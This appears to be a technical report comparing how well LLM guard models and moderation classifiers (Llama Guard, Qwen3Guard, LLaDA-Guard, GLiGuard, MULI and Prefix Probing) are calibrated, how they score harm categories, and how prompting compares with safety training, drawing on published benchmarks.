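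Batch calibration uses the same formula but replaces p(y | space) with the label's average probability over a batch of M unlabelled conversations, (1/M) Σ p(y | x_i). It therefore treats mostly "safe" verdicts in a batch as a sign of bias towards "safe".

The corrections had these effects on Llama Guard 3's average ECE:

| Correction | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.161 | 0.220 |
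| Contextual calibration | 0.154 | 0.306 |
| Batch calibration | 0.213 | 0.237 |

Contextual calibration helped slightly on prompts but made responses worse. Much of this is explained by the probabilities the model gives when a space replaces the text. With a space as the prompt, "safe" had a probability of 0.905 and "unsafe" 0.095, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.905 / 0.095, or about 9.5. For responses, with a space in place of both messages, "safe" had a probability of 0.988, so the correction multiplies the odds by about 82. An "unsafe" score of 0.20 becomes 0.70 for a prompt and 0.95 for a response.

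Even the small gain on prompts depends on the choice of datasets. Contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on the five datasets in which at least 43 percent of the prompts were harmful. It raised ECE on the two in which less than a third were harmful, from 0.139 to 0.283 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 0.145 to 0.217 on ToxicChat. Most products receive a much smaller share of harmful prompts than any of these datasets contain, so contextual calibration would probably make their scores less accurate.

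Batch calibration has the opposite problem when every prompt in the batch is harmful. If the average "unsafe" score is a correct 0.95, the correction turns a score of 0.95 into 0.50. On the two all-harmful datasets, Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.233 (HarmBench) and from 0.076 to 0.249 (SimpleSafetyTests). The method is just as unsuitable for ordinary traffic. If the average "unsafe" score is 0.02, a typical harmless conversation would also end up at 0.50.

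Temperature scaling is the safest of the three, but it needs suitable examples. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on XSTest and used it for every dataset. For Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix responses, this raised ECE from 0.111 to 0.130, while a temperature chosen on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data lowered it to 0.086. On WildGuardMix prompts, the XSTest temperature barely changed ECE (0.205 to 0.204), while the one chosen on WildGuardMix lowered it to 0.164. A hundred labelled conversations from an operator's own product may therefore be more useful than a larger public dataset.

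Hu got larger improvements for six general-purpose models. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperatures this high mean that the original scores were far too extreme. It helped that the examples used to choose the temperature came from the same seven benchmarks as the test items. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118, but the model still flagged the 85 percent of benign items that it had flagged before, only with less confidence. Temperature can't correct a bias towards one label, because it moves every score towards 0.5 without moving any across it.

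### Scoring the text instead of the label

*Safety Reconstructed* presents a guard model called LLaDA-Guard that gets its probability in a different way. Llama Guard computes the probability of each label given the text. LLaDA-Guard computes the probability of the text given each label, and chooses the label that makes the text more likely. It is built on LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in hidden tokens. Scoring a text takes four steps:

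1. Put the label "unsafe" in the input and hide a random 15 percent of the tokens in the text.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct hidden tokens. Multiply the sum by the text's total number of tokens divided by the number of hidden ones, which gives an estimate for the whole text.
3. Do the same with the label "safe".
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first.

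The difference is the score s:

s = log P(text | context, unsafe) − log P(text | context, safe)

When the model judges a response, the user's prompt stays visible as context. Suppose three of a text's 20 tokens are hidden, and the log-probabilities of those three sum to −4.0 under "unsafe" and −4.3 under "safe". Multiplying the difference of 0.3 by 20/3 gives s = 2.0, so the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^−s), or 0.88. The hidden tokens are chosen at random, so LLaDA-Guard reduces noise by averaging three choices for each label, which takes six runs of the model.

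The last formula is Bayes' rule with the assumption that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If only 1 percent of a product's traffic is harmful and s is 2.0, the formula gives a probability of 0.88, but Bayes' rule with the true rate gives 0.07. The operator can correct for this by adding the logarithm of the true odds of harm, here ln(0.01 / 0.99), to s.

The table below shows averages over seven datasets, none of which was used to train LLaDA-Guard. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Confident mistakes increase it most.

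| Model | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the thirteen models compared, but Llama Guard 3 was close behind and did better on two of the seven datasets. More than half of the gap between LLaDA-Guard and Qwen3Guard comes from OpenAI's moderation dataset and a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe and probably raised its error on harmless text.

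Llama Guard 4's ECE is unremarkable, but its negative log-likelihood is more than three times that of Llama Guard 3. It must have given some wrong labels a probability close to 1. The loss on an example is 9.2 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.0001, but only 2.3 when it gets 0.1.

*Safety Reconstructed* also compares the models' overconfident error rates, the share of all texts that a model misclassified with over 90 percent confidence. LLaDA-Guard had a low ECE and a low overconfident error rate, while Qwen3Guard was substantially worse on both. In another test, each guard model scored growing portions of XSTest prompts, starting from the left and adding 10 percent at a time. For the models that predict a verdict token, the "unsafe" score often jumped from low to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually.

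These results don't prove that scoring the text causes better calibration. In the paper's most direct comparison, the same trained model predicts the verdict token instead, and its average AUPRC on five datasets falls from 0.916 to 0.889. That comparison doesn't include ECE, and it puts the verdict token at a disadvantage because LLaDA-Guard's training was designed for scoring the text. LLaDA-Guard also gives only a safe-or-unsafe score, without harm categories.

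### How overconfidence affects category scores

An error in the verdict's probability carries over to every category score that includes it. Suppose 80 percent of conversations of a certain kind are harmful, but Llama Guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99. After "unsafe", three categories have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being listed first.

| Score | With the model's 0.99 | With the correct 0.80 |
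|---|---|---|
| First category | 0.495 | 0.40 |
| Second category | 0.297 | 0.24 |
| Third category | 0.198 | 0.16 |
| Benign (one minus the sum) | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Each category score is too high by about a quarter, and the benign probability is 20 times too low. If the model were instead overconfident in "safe", the benign probability would be close to 1 and all the category scores close to 0. The category scores can't correct this, because they only divide the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token.

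When the scores come from separate runs, as in one-vs-all prompting, each has its own error, and their sum includes all of these errors. If fourteen scores are each too high by 0.02, their sum is too high by 0.28. Independent errors of about 0.02 in either direction would partly cancel, leaving a typical error in the sum of 0.02 × √14, or about 0.07. But the same model produces all fourteen scores, so their errors are quite likely to be in the same direction.

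Temperature scaling can help, but the operator must apply it to the logits before computing and summing category scores. In the Llama Guard example, a temperature of about 3.3 on the verdict's logits turns 0.99 into 0.80. Multiplying by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then gives the correct scores in the table. If the operator instead converts each of the three finished scores to a logit, divides by 3.3 and converts back, the scores become 0.50, 0.44 and 0.40. These sum to 1.33, which makes the benign probability −0.33.

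Temperature needs more care when the model outputs a single category, because "benign" is then only one of many labels. Suppose "benign" has a logit of 3, two harm categories have 2 each and a third has 0. The harmful categories total 0.44 at T = 1 and 0.59 at T = 2, so at the higher temperature a threshold of 0.5 on the total blocks the text even though "benign" is still the most probable label. Raising the temperature further makes the labels more equally probable, and with fourteen harm categories the harmful total would approach 14/15, or 0.93. The operator should therefore check the calibration of the harmful total here as well as that of the top label.

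### Calibration for each harm category

No published test appears to measure a guard model's calibration separately for each harm category. Liu and colleagues, Hu and *Safety Reconstructed* measure the calibration of the safe-or-unsafe verdict, and Yadav uses one harm score per guard model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a study of classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, reports accuracy for each kind of harm but only an overall ECE.

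*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, defines a suitable measure called classwise ECE. To compute it, an evaluator treats each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative, calculates the ECE for each class, and takes the average. For a harm category such as hate speech, the evaluator would compare the average hate speech score in each bin with the share of texts in that bin that contain hate speech.

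*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) shows why the evaluator should keep the categories separate. Opposite errors can cancel out when all the categories share the same bins. Suppose a guard model gives 100 texts a hate score of 0.8 and another 100 a privacy score of 0.8. If 95 of the first group and 65 of the second are true violations, the combined share is 0.80 and the ECE is zero, even though the score is off by 0.15 in each category.

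The ECE can also be low for a rare category even when its high scores are unreliable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts get a self-harm score of 0.9, but only ten of those 20 are about self-harm, and the other 980 correctly score about 0. The gap of 0.4 between the score and the actual rate affects only 2% of the texts, so the ECE is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. Henning and colleagues therefore put scores above and below 0.5 into separate bins and give every bin the same weight. With one bin on each side, the error in this example would be 0.20.

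Henning and colleagues tested this measure on news topics and medical codes. For language models that write a list of labels, they used the probability of each label's first token as the confidence in that label, much like the conditional score for a Llama Guard category. The language models were less well calibrated than the best smaller classifiers with an output for each label. Henning and colleagues call the calibration of such lists an open challenge. Harm categories may behave differently, but there is no evidence that Llama Guard's category scores are any more accurate.

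Correcting the categories is also harder than correcting the verdict. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites earlier results in which temperature scaling calibrated the top label better than vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, but calibrated the individual classes worse. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) gives a small counterexample showing that the highest score for each text may be miscalibrated even if every category is calibrated on its own. Picking the highest score favours categories whose scores are too high for that text. An operator who acts only on the top category should therefore measure the calibration of the top score separately.

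Such measurements need many labelled examples. Meta's first evaluation data, for instance, has only about 22 self-harm prompts, which would be too few to fill ten bins. With so few examples, an operator can still compare the average self-harm score with the share of texts that are about self-harm, which would at least show whether the scores are much too high or much too low overall.

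## Is prompting enough, or does the model need safety training?

Any language model that follows instructions can serve as a harm classifier, so a guard model is worth training only if it does better than a general model with a good prompt. The two now perform about equally well at deciding whether something is safe or unsafe, but general models are less reliable at telling harm categories apart. Chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have had safety training too, but it trained them to refuse harmful requests rather than to classify harm.

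### Early comparisons

In 2023, prompting alone did much worse than safety training. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to chatbots, Llama 2 7B scored an AUPRC of zero because its output was malformed. Llama Guard scored 0.626 without training on any ToxicChat examples, and OpenAI's moderation API scored 0.588.

The zero is weak evidence about Llama 2's ability to classify harm, since the model failed at the output format. In a second, more informative experiment, Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both models on ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed only 20 percent of the training data to match Llama 2 7B trained on all of it. Llama 2 had probably learned the format long before it had trained on the full dataset, so most of Llama Guard's advantage must have come from its earlier safety training.

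GPT-4 could follow the format. On Meta's test prompts it caught more harmful content than Llama Guard (a recall of 0.947 against 0.864) but raised more false alarms (a precision of 0.717 against 0.880). Its precision for single categories was much lower, at 0.039 for self-harm and 0.052 for weapons. The precision and recall figures imply roughly 620 false positives in almost every category, which is what would happen if Meta had counted the same wrongly flagged benign prompts against each category in turn. The test had only about two dozen self-harm prompts, so 620 false alarms are enough to lower precision to about 0.04, and the low figures don't show that GPT-4 confused the categories.

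*ShieldGemma* has better evidence of confusion between categories, reporting that GPT-4 classified 76 percent of hate speech items as harassment too. Genuine overlap explains little of this, because only 141 items in the whole test set violate more than one policy. The set has 895 hate speech items, so at most 16 percent of them could also be harassment according to the human raters. Google's team notes that the comparison is unfavourable to GPT-4, because its own models had trained on similar data. On ToxicChat, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.683, close to the 0.694 of the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and above Llama Guard's 0.616. So by 2024 a prompted model could already beat Llama Guard at deciding whether a prompt was harmful.

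### One base model, with and without safety training

A result from November 2025 seems to go further. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same base model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of training as a classifier. Praharaj and Kasundra scored both by marginal probability, the total probability of all the lists that contain a category:

| Model | Synthetic AUC | Synthetic F1 | BeaverTails AUC | BeaverTails F1 |
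|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.934 | 0.738 | 0.809 | 0.424 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.805 | 0.449 |

The general model ranked the synthetic items better, but the guard model had a higher F1 on both datasets. This is possible because F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking.

The synthetic test also favours a model that calls everything unsafe, because it contains no harmless items to reveal false alarms. A model that gives lower "unsafe" probabilities is penalised, because a category's marginal probability cannot exceed the probability of "unsafe". If Llama Guard 3 gives a mild item an "unsafe" probability of 0.3, no category can score above 0.3 for it, however clearly the model identifies the kind of harm. A model that gives every item an "unsafe" probability of 0.99 avoids this penalty.

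General-purpose models, including a version of Llama 3.3 70B, built and filtered the dataset, so the remaining items are probably easy for a general-purpose model. The result still supports the narrower claim that, when text is already known to be harmful, an untuned 8-billion-parameter model can rank the categories about as well as a guard model. The near tie in AUC on BeaverTails also suggests this.

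### False alarms and missed harm

The benchmark in Hu's *Safety-Flag* supplies the benign items that the synthetic test lacks. About half of the items in its seven datasets are benign, and each general model has to choose between "(A)" for flagging the content and "(B)" for leaving it alone. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised by far the most false alarms:

| Prompted model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
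|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Hu also ran four guard models on six of the datasets. All four flagged a smaller share of benign items than the open general models' average of 32.9 percent, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. Many of these misses probably reflect the models' policies, since a guard model trained on a few kinds of harm can't be expected to flag the others.

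Llama's 85 percent may be due partly to the prompt rather than the model. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) simply asked eight general models whether each input was harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 0.829 on five datasets, two of which come from the same sources as Hu's. Hu's error rates work out to an F1 of 0.67 for the harmful class, the score a model would get on balanced data by flagging everything. The datasets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the wording and answer format matter a great deal.

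Hu's own checks support this. Swapping the letters for the two answers changed whether the model flagged too many items or too few in 4 of 12 model-dataset combinations, all involving Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering flagged only 16.5 percent of benign items, so the base model evidently can tell most of them from harmful ones. An operator who relies on prompting should test several prompts, including one with the letters swapped, before attributing errors to the model or trusting its results.

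When Yang and colleagues asked directly, all eight general models had an average F1 between 0.829 and 0.867. Among the safety-trained models, Llama Guard 3 had 0.789, Llama Guard 4 had 0.746, and Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard both had 0.856. Other evaluations had similar results. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the leading general and specialised systems detected harmful content about equally well and differed mainly in speed. For the binary decision, the main benefit of safety training is now a smaller and faster model.

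Safety training can also give a model a usable score. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) computes average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, for open classifiers and the Perspective API. It reports only precision and recall for GPT-5.1, because the prompted model returned only labels.

### Telling the categories apart

Most of these benchmarks merge all harms into one label, which hides whether a model applies the particular rule in its prompt. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this with three rules that separately forbid offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. A user who asks how to get away with murder breaks the rule on intent but not the rule on instructions, because the request contains none. Llama 3.1 70B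 flagged the request under both.

To get labels for each rule, they had GPT-4.1 score every text on six features, such as the strength of its language and the detail of any procedure, and then applied fixed thresholds. The majority view of five human annotators matched these labels in 82 to 98 percent of a 200-item sample, depending on the rule. The important cases are those where the text breaks exactly one of the two rules on intent and instructions. The table shows how often each model got both verdicts right:

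| Model | Dataset | Same label under both rules | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Civil Comments | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI moderation data | 85% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Civil Comments | 99% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI moderation data | 91% | 47% |

This newer error is the same kind as GPT-4's confusion of hate speech with harassment. In one-vs-all prompting, a model that confuses two related categories would give them nearly the same score. Both models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

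Prompted models also overlook rarer harms when a text contains several. *GMP* (Dong, She et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on 1,400 texts. Of these, 980 were harmful, and most of the harmful ones broke several rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79, which pools all the labels, but a macro-F1 of 0.54, which averages the F1 of each category. The micro-F1 depends heavily on insults, which have 575 examples, and hardly at all on drug abuse, which has 34. The scores for rare categories are noisy because they have so few examples, but a gap of 0.25 is too wide to be noise alone.

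Training a model on the harm categories seems to help, although the direct evidence is weaker than it looks. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model to assign a chatbot's reply to one class from a short list of harms. It had a higher F1 than every prompted model they tried, including some several times its size, except Gemma 12B, which matched it on two of three datasets. But the labels used to score the models came from Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, and the trained model had learned from labels of the same kind, so part of its advantage is familiarity with how Granite Guardian labels replies. The prompted models also had to write out a number for each class, a cruder method than reading token probabilities.

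### Adapting a guard model through its prompt

A guard model's training fixes a policy that may not be the operator's own. Inan and colleagues measured how far the prompt can make up for this, using 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy:

| Categories in Llama Guard's prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's, with short descriptions | 0.847 |
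| OpenAI's, with descriptions and examples | 0.872 |

OpenAI's moderation API, developed for this policy, scored 0.856. The new categories alone raised the model's score by only 0.010, presumably because most texts that are harmful under one taxonomy are also harmful under the other. Adding examples raised it by another 0.025. Each category had two to four examples, including harmless texts that resemble violations, which show the model where the boundary lies. Eight categories therefore add 16 to 32 texts to every prompt. Prefix caching reduces the extra computation if these texts come before the conversation.

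Adaptation was harder for individual categories. Llama Guard's taxonomy has a single category for violence and hate, and the model didn't distinguish OpenAI's separate categories for hate, hateful threats and violence. Examples narrowed such gaps but didn't close them. However, Campbell and colleagues found that most of their prompted models did better without examples.

Policies that permit something usually considered harmful are a harder test. Dong and colleagues wrote four policies, including one for an esports chat that forbids insults about gender but allows other insults. The models often failed to adjust their verdicts to the policy, especially when it allowed content they had learned to reject in safety training.

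Fine-tuning can make a model worse at adapting to a different policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports an experiment with five policies ordered by strictness, in which a model fine-tuned on the policy at one extreme called every image safe and scored zero on the other four. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) likewise found that image classifiers could often recognise risky content but didn't consistently revise the verdict when the policy changed. Meta removes and renumbers categories during training to try to prevent this problem, but fine-tuning a guard model on a single fixed policy gives up that protection.

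### Reading a chatbot's own reaction

Two methods detect harmful requests from the probability a chatbot gives to refusals, without a guard model or a classification prompt. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests gives refusals a higher probability when a request is harmful, even if it goes on to answer.

The first is MULI, short for Moderation Using LLM Introspection, which Hu, Piet and colleagues, in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, presented in 2024. It works as follows:

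1. Send the user's request to the chatbot as usual, and take the probability p_i of every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply.
2. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln p_i − ln(1 − p_i), and rescale it using the mean and spread of that token's log-odds in the training data.
3. Multiply each result by a trained weight and add everything up, along with a constant. The total is the score.

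Suppose the probability that a chatbot starts its reply with "Sorry" is 0.001 after a harmless request and 0.02 after a harmful one. The chatbot will almost certainly not start with "Sorry" in either case, and the probabilities differ by only 0.019, but the log-odds differ by 3, at −6.9 and −3.9. When Hu and colleagues trained the same detector on probabilities instead of log-odds, its AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.913 to 0.365.

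The weights come from sparse logistic regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to nearly zero, so the score depends on a limited set of informative tokens. This matters because there are tens of thousands of tokens and only about 5,000 training prompts.

The next table gives the share of toxic prompts that each detector caught when it could flag only 0.1 percent of benign ones:

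| Detector | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI moderation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI, trained on ToxicChat | 42.5% | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| MULI, trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M | 33.4% | 66.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 6.1% | 63.7% | 15.1% |

The ToxicChat comparison, 42.5 percent against 5.3, overstates MULI's advantage because MULI was trained on that dataset and Llama Guard was not. The version of MULI trained on other data still caught 33.4 percent. On the OpenAI data, which neither version was trained on, the lead over Llama Guard is much smaller. The false positive limit is also so strict that a detector may flag only four of ToxicChat's 4,721 benign test prompts, so a few mislabelled prompts could change the outcome. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, MULI caught 81.2 percent on ToxicChat and Llama Guard 49.7 percent.

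MULI's accuracy depends on the chatbot's safety training. At the 0.1 percent limit on ToxicChat, a detector built on Llama 3 8B caught 28.7 percent of toxic prompts, while one built on GPT-2, which has no safety training, caught 9.4 percent. Detectors also tended to work better when built on chatbots that resisted jailbreaks better. Because the method relies on the developer's existing safety training, a user who removes that training by fine-tuning would probably disable the detector too.

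Prefix Probing, from December 2025, replaces the trained weights with a comparison of whole phrases. Yang and colleagues take a few typical openings of a refusal, such as an apology, and a few openings of a helpful answer. For each opening they compute the average log-probability per token, given the user's request. The score is

s(x) = (mean over refusal openings) − (mean over agreement openings)

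If the refusal openings average −1.2 per token and the agreement openings average −2.0, the score is 0.8, and the system flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold. With prefix caching, only the short openings need extra computation, which took 3 to 15 milliseconds, depending on the model.

The choice of openings matters a lot for some models. With hand-written openings, Qwen3 8B had an AUC of 0.299, which is worse than chance. An automatic search raised it to 0.840 by building openings token by token and keeping those whose probability differed most between a few dozen harmful and harmless requests. The search barely changed the AUC for Qwen2.5 72B (0.912 to 0.915).

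With the searched openings, Qwen2.5 72B had an average F1 of 0.861, slightly above Qwen3Guard 8B and above its own result when asked directly (0.849). Qwen3 32B did clearly better when asked directly (0.859) than with the searched openings (0.786).

### Why neither method gives harm categories

A chatbot can open with the same apology whether the request is about bombs, stolen credit cards or racial abuse. Both methods reduce the chatbot's reaction to a single number, and both learn from examples labelled only as harmful or harmless. Neither puts a harm taxonomy in the prompt, so the operator can't remove a category or ask about a specific one. Subtracting a calibrated score from one would give the probability that a request is benign, but neither method produces category probabilities to add up.

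A developer could train a separate set of MULI weights for each category, or search for reply openings that mention a particular harm. Whether either would work depends on how much the start of a reply reveals about the reason for refusing, which neither paper tests.

Refusal is also the wrong signal for some harms. One of the toxic prompts that MULI scored lowest was a question about whether there is a reason to live or die. A good chatbot answers that question with support, so a detector based on refusal is likely to miss it. An operator could still use either method as a first check that takes little compute, and send only the high-scoring requests to Llama Guard to be categorized. But messages about suicide should go to Llama Guard regardless of the first score.

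## How does it compare with classifiers that have an output for each category?

Llama Guard's category scores come from the probabilities of the category lists it might write. A fixed-output classifier instead has a trained numerical output for each category, so it scores all of them in one run without generating text.

### How a fixed-output classifier works

Most of the classifier is a neural network that turns the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network can be a language model like the one inside Llama Guard, or a text encoder, which is usually smaller and computes such vectors without predicting the next token. In most encoders, unlike most language models, the result for each token depends on the text on both sides of it.

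The last layer has one set of trained weights for each category. If h is the vector, and w_c and b_c are the weights and the constant for category c, the category's logit is

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The dot means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding the results. A language model computes its next-token logits in much the same way, with one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Llama Guard's "unsafe" score is therefore similar to a fixed output. The categories differ more, because Llama Guard writes them one after another.

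The classifier turns the logits into probabilities with either softmax or a sigmoid. The sigmoid uses only the category's own logit: p_c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_c)). Suppose a threat against a religious group gets these logits:

| Category | Logit | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| Hate | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.268 |
| Privacy | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Sum | | 1.659 | 1.000 |

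If the hate logit rose to 3, the sigmoid score for violence would stay at 0.881, but its softmax score would fall to 0.268, even though the text would be no less violent. Sigmoids therefore suit categories that can apply together, while softmax suits categories that exclude one another.

Developers train each sigmoid output on a separate yes-or-no question, as in one-vs-all prompting, but all the outputs share one run of the network. Like inclusion probabilities, the scores don't have to sum to one, because several categories can apply at once. The complement rule, which subtracts the sum of the scores from one, would give this text a benign probability of −0.659. A developer who wants a benign probability has to train a separate output for it.

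### Three designs

OpenAI's moderation endpoint was the best-known example when Meta released Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues describe it as a GPT-based multi-label classifier with eleven categories, including hate, threatening hate, self-harm and instructions for self-harm. It returned a probability and a yes-or-no label for each category, and one overall label, but no probability that the text was benign. Threatening hate is a form of hate, so a hateful threat could get a high score in both categories.

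Qwen3Guard-Stream has a trained output layer on top of a Qwen3 language model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, one part of this layer applies softmax to the three verdicts and another applies it to the harm categories, with separate versions of both parts for prompts and responses. Alibaba trained the category part only on controversial or unsafe texts, and softmax makes its scores sum to one even for harmless text. The category scores are therefore only useful when multiplied by the probability that the text is controversial or unsafe. If "safe" has a probability of 0.70 and violence has a category score of 0.60, the combined score for violence is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The combined scores for all categories sum to 0.30, so here the complement rule gives the correct benign probability of 0.70.

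Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a design that is partly fixed and partly prompted. GLiGuard is a text encoder from the company Fastino Labs with 0.3 billion parameters, and it scores a text in five steps:

1. Write out the tasks and their labels, with a marker token before each label, and add the text after them.
2. Run the encoder once over the whole input.
3. Take the vector at each label's marker. It depends on the label, the other labels and the text.
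4. Apply the same small trained network to each vector to get a logit.
5. Apply softmax to "safe" and "unsafe", and a sigmoid to each harm category.

The categories are therefore part of the input, as with Llama Guard, but each one gets its own score without any generated text. There are fourteen harm categories, including "other", plus a benign label. The benign label has its own sigmoid, so its score can be inconsistent with the rest. For example, a text could get 0.6 for benign and 0.7 for violence.

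GLiGuard's sigmoids allow several categories to score high, but the model may not have learned to do this from its training labels. Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign one category to each unsafe text, so a second violation in the same text counted as a negative example. Llama Guard's first training set had the same limitation. Classifiers with fixed outputs can also be poorly calibrated. Early versions of GLiGuard were overconfident, and the team added a penalty to the training objective to reduce this.

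### The 2023 comparison with moderation APIs

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two services that return a score for each category. The table gives the AUPRC for the overall safe-or-unsafe decision:

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
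| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's API each scored higher on their own developer's data. Meta's test items came from the same labelled dataset as Llama Guard's training examples, and OpenAI had trained its API on data similar to its own test set. The large gap on Meta's data therefore mostly reflects how well each system matched Meta's policy. On OpenAI's data, the difference of 0.009 over 1,680 examples is too small to rank the two systems.

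ToxicChat is the fairest of these tests, because neither system had trained on it. Llama Guard's prompt included a description of what ToxicChat counts as toxic, which the APIs could not use. This is an advantage of prompting and is fair to test. But Llama Guard was also much larger than the models behind the APIs, according to Inan and colleagues, so its lead of 0.038 could come from its size.

The scores for single categories show the policy mismatch more clearly. OpenAI's API had no category for weapons or controlled substances, and it scored close to chance on both. On weapons prompts, its AUPRC was 0.035, compared with 0.798 for Llama Guard. Meta's test data probably included about 42 weapons prompts and 1,800 safe ones, so random scores would have had an AUPRC of about 0.02. On controlled substances, the API's AUPRC was 0.085. The API did have a category for self-harm, where its AUPRC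 was 0.417 for prompts and 0.666 for responses, still well below Llama Guard's 0.842 and 0.943.

These category figures come from two scoring rules. Inan and colleagues used one-vs-all scoring for Llama Guard, which counts texts with other harms as negative examples. They used one-vs-benign scoring for the APIs, which counts only benign texts as negatives, because the APIs' categories don't correspond to Meta's.

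One-vs-benign scoring is an easier test than one-vs-all scoring. Suppose a test has 10 weapons prompts, 90 prompts with other harms and 900 harmless ones, and a classifier scores every harmful prompt at 0.9 for weapons and every harmless one at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 100 prompts, of which 10 are about weapons, so its one-vs-all precision is 0.10. One-vs-benign scoring leaves out the 90 prompts with other harms, which raises precision to 1.00 even though the classifier doesn't distinguish weapons from other harms.

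Inan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the APIs' results too optimistic. Because the unequal scoring favoured the APIs, it can't explain Llama Guard's lead in the individual categories. It doesn't affect the overall figures in the table, where each API's score was its highest category score.

### Results from 2026

In June 2026, researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA and elsewhere published *BELLS-O*, a benchmark that compares newer systems on equal terms. They later revised it. The prompt test has 1,400 items, with 100 for each of eleven harm categories and 300 harmless ones. Roughly 30 percent of the harmful prompts are hand-written, 40 percent come from public datasets, and an uncensored Mistral model generated the rest. In an early run, a small Mistral model detected a suspiciously high 97 percent of the harmful prompts. This fell to 94 percent after another model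 paraphrased the generated prompts to remove Mistral's style. The response test has 1,300 pairs of prompts and replies, all written by language models, and leaves out hate speech.

The table covers five of the systems. Omni-moderation is the newer version of OpenAI's moderation service, from September 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a general-purpose open model, which the team asked whether each text was harmful.

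| System | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
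| omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 | free |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 | $0.05 |

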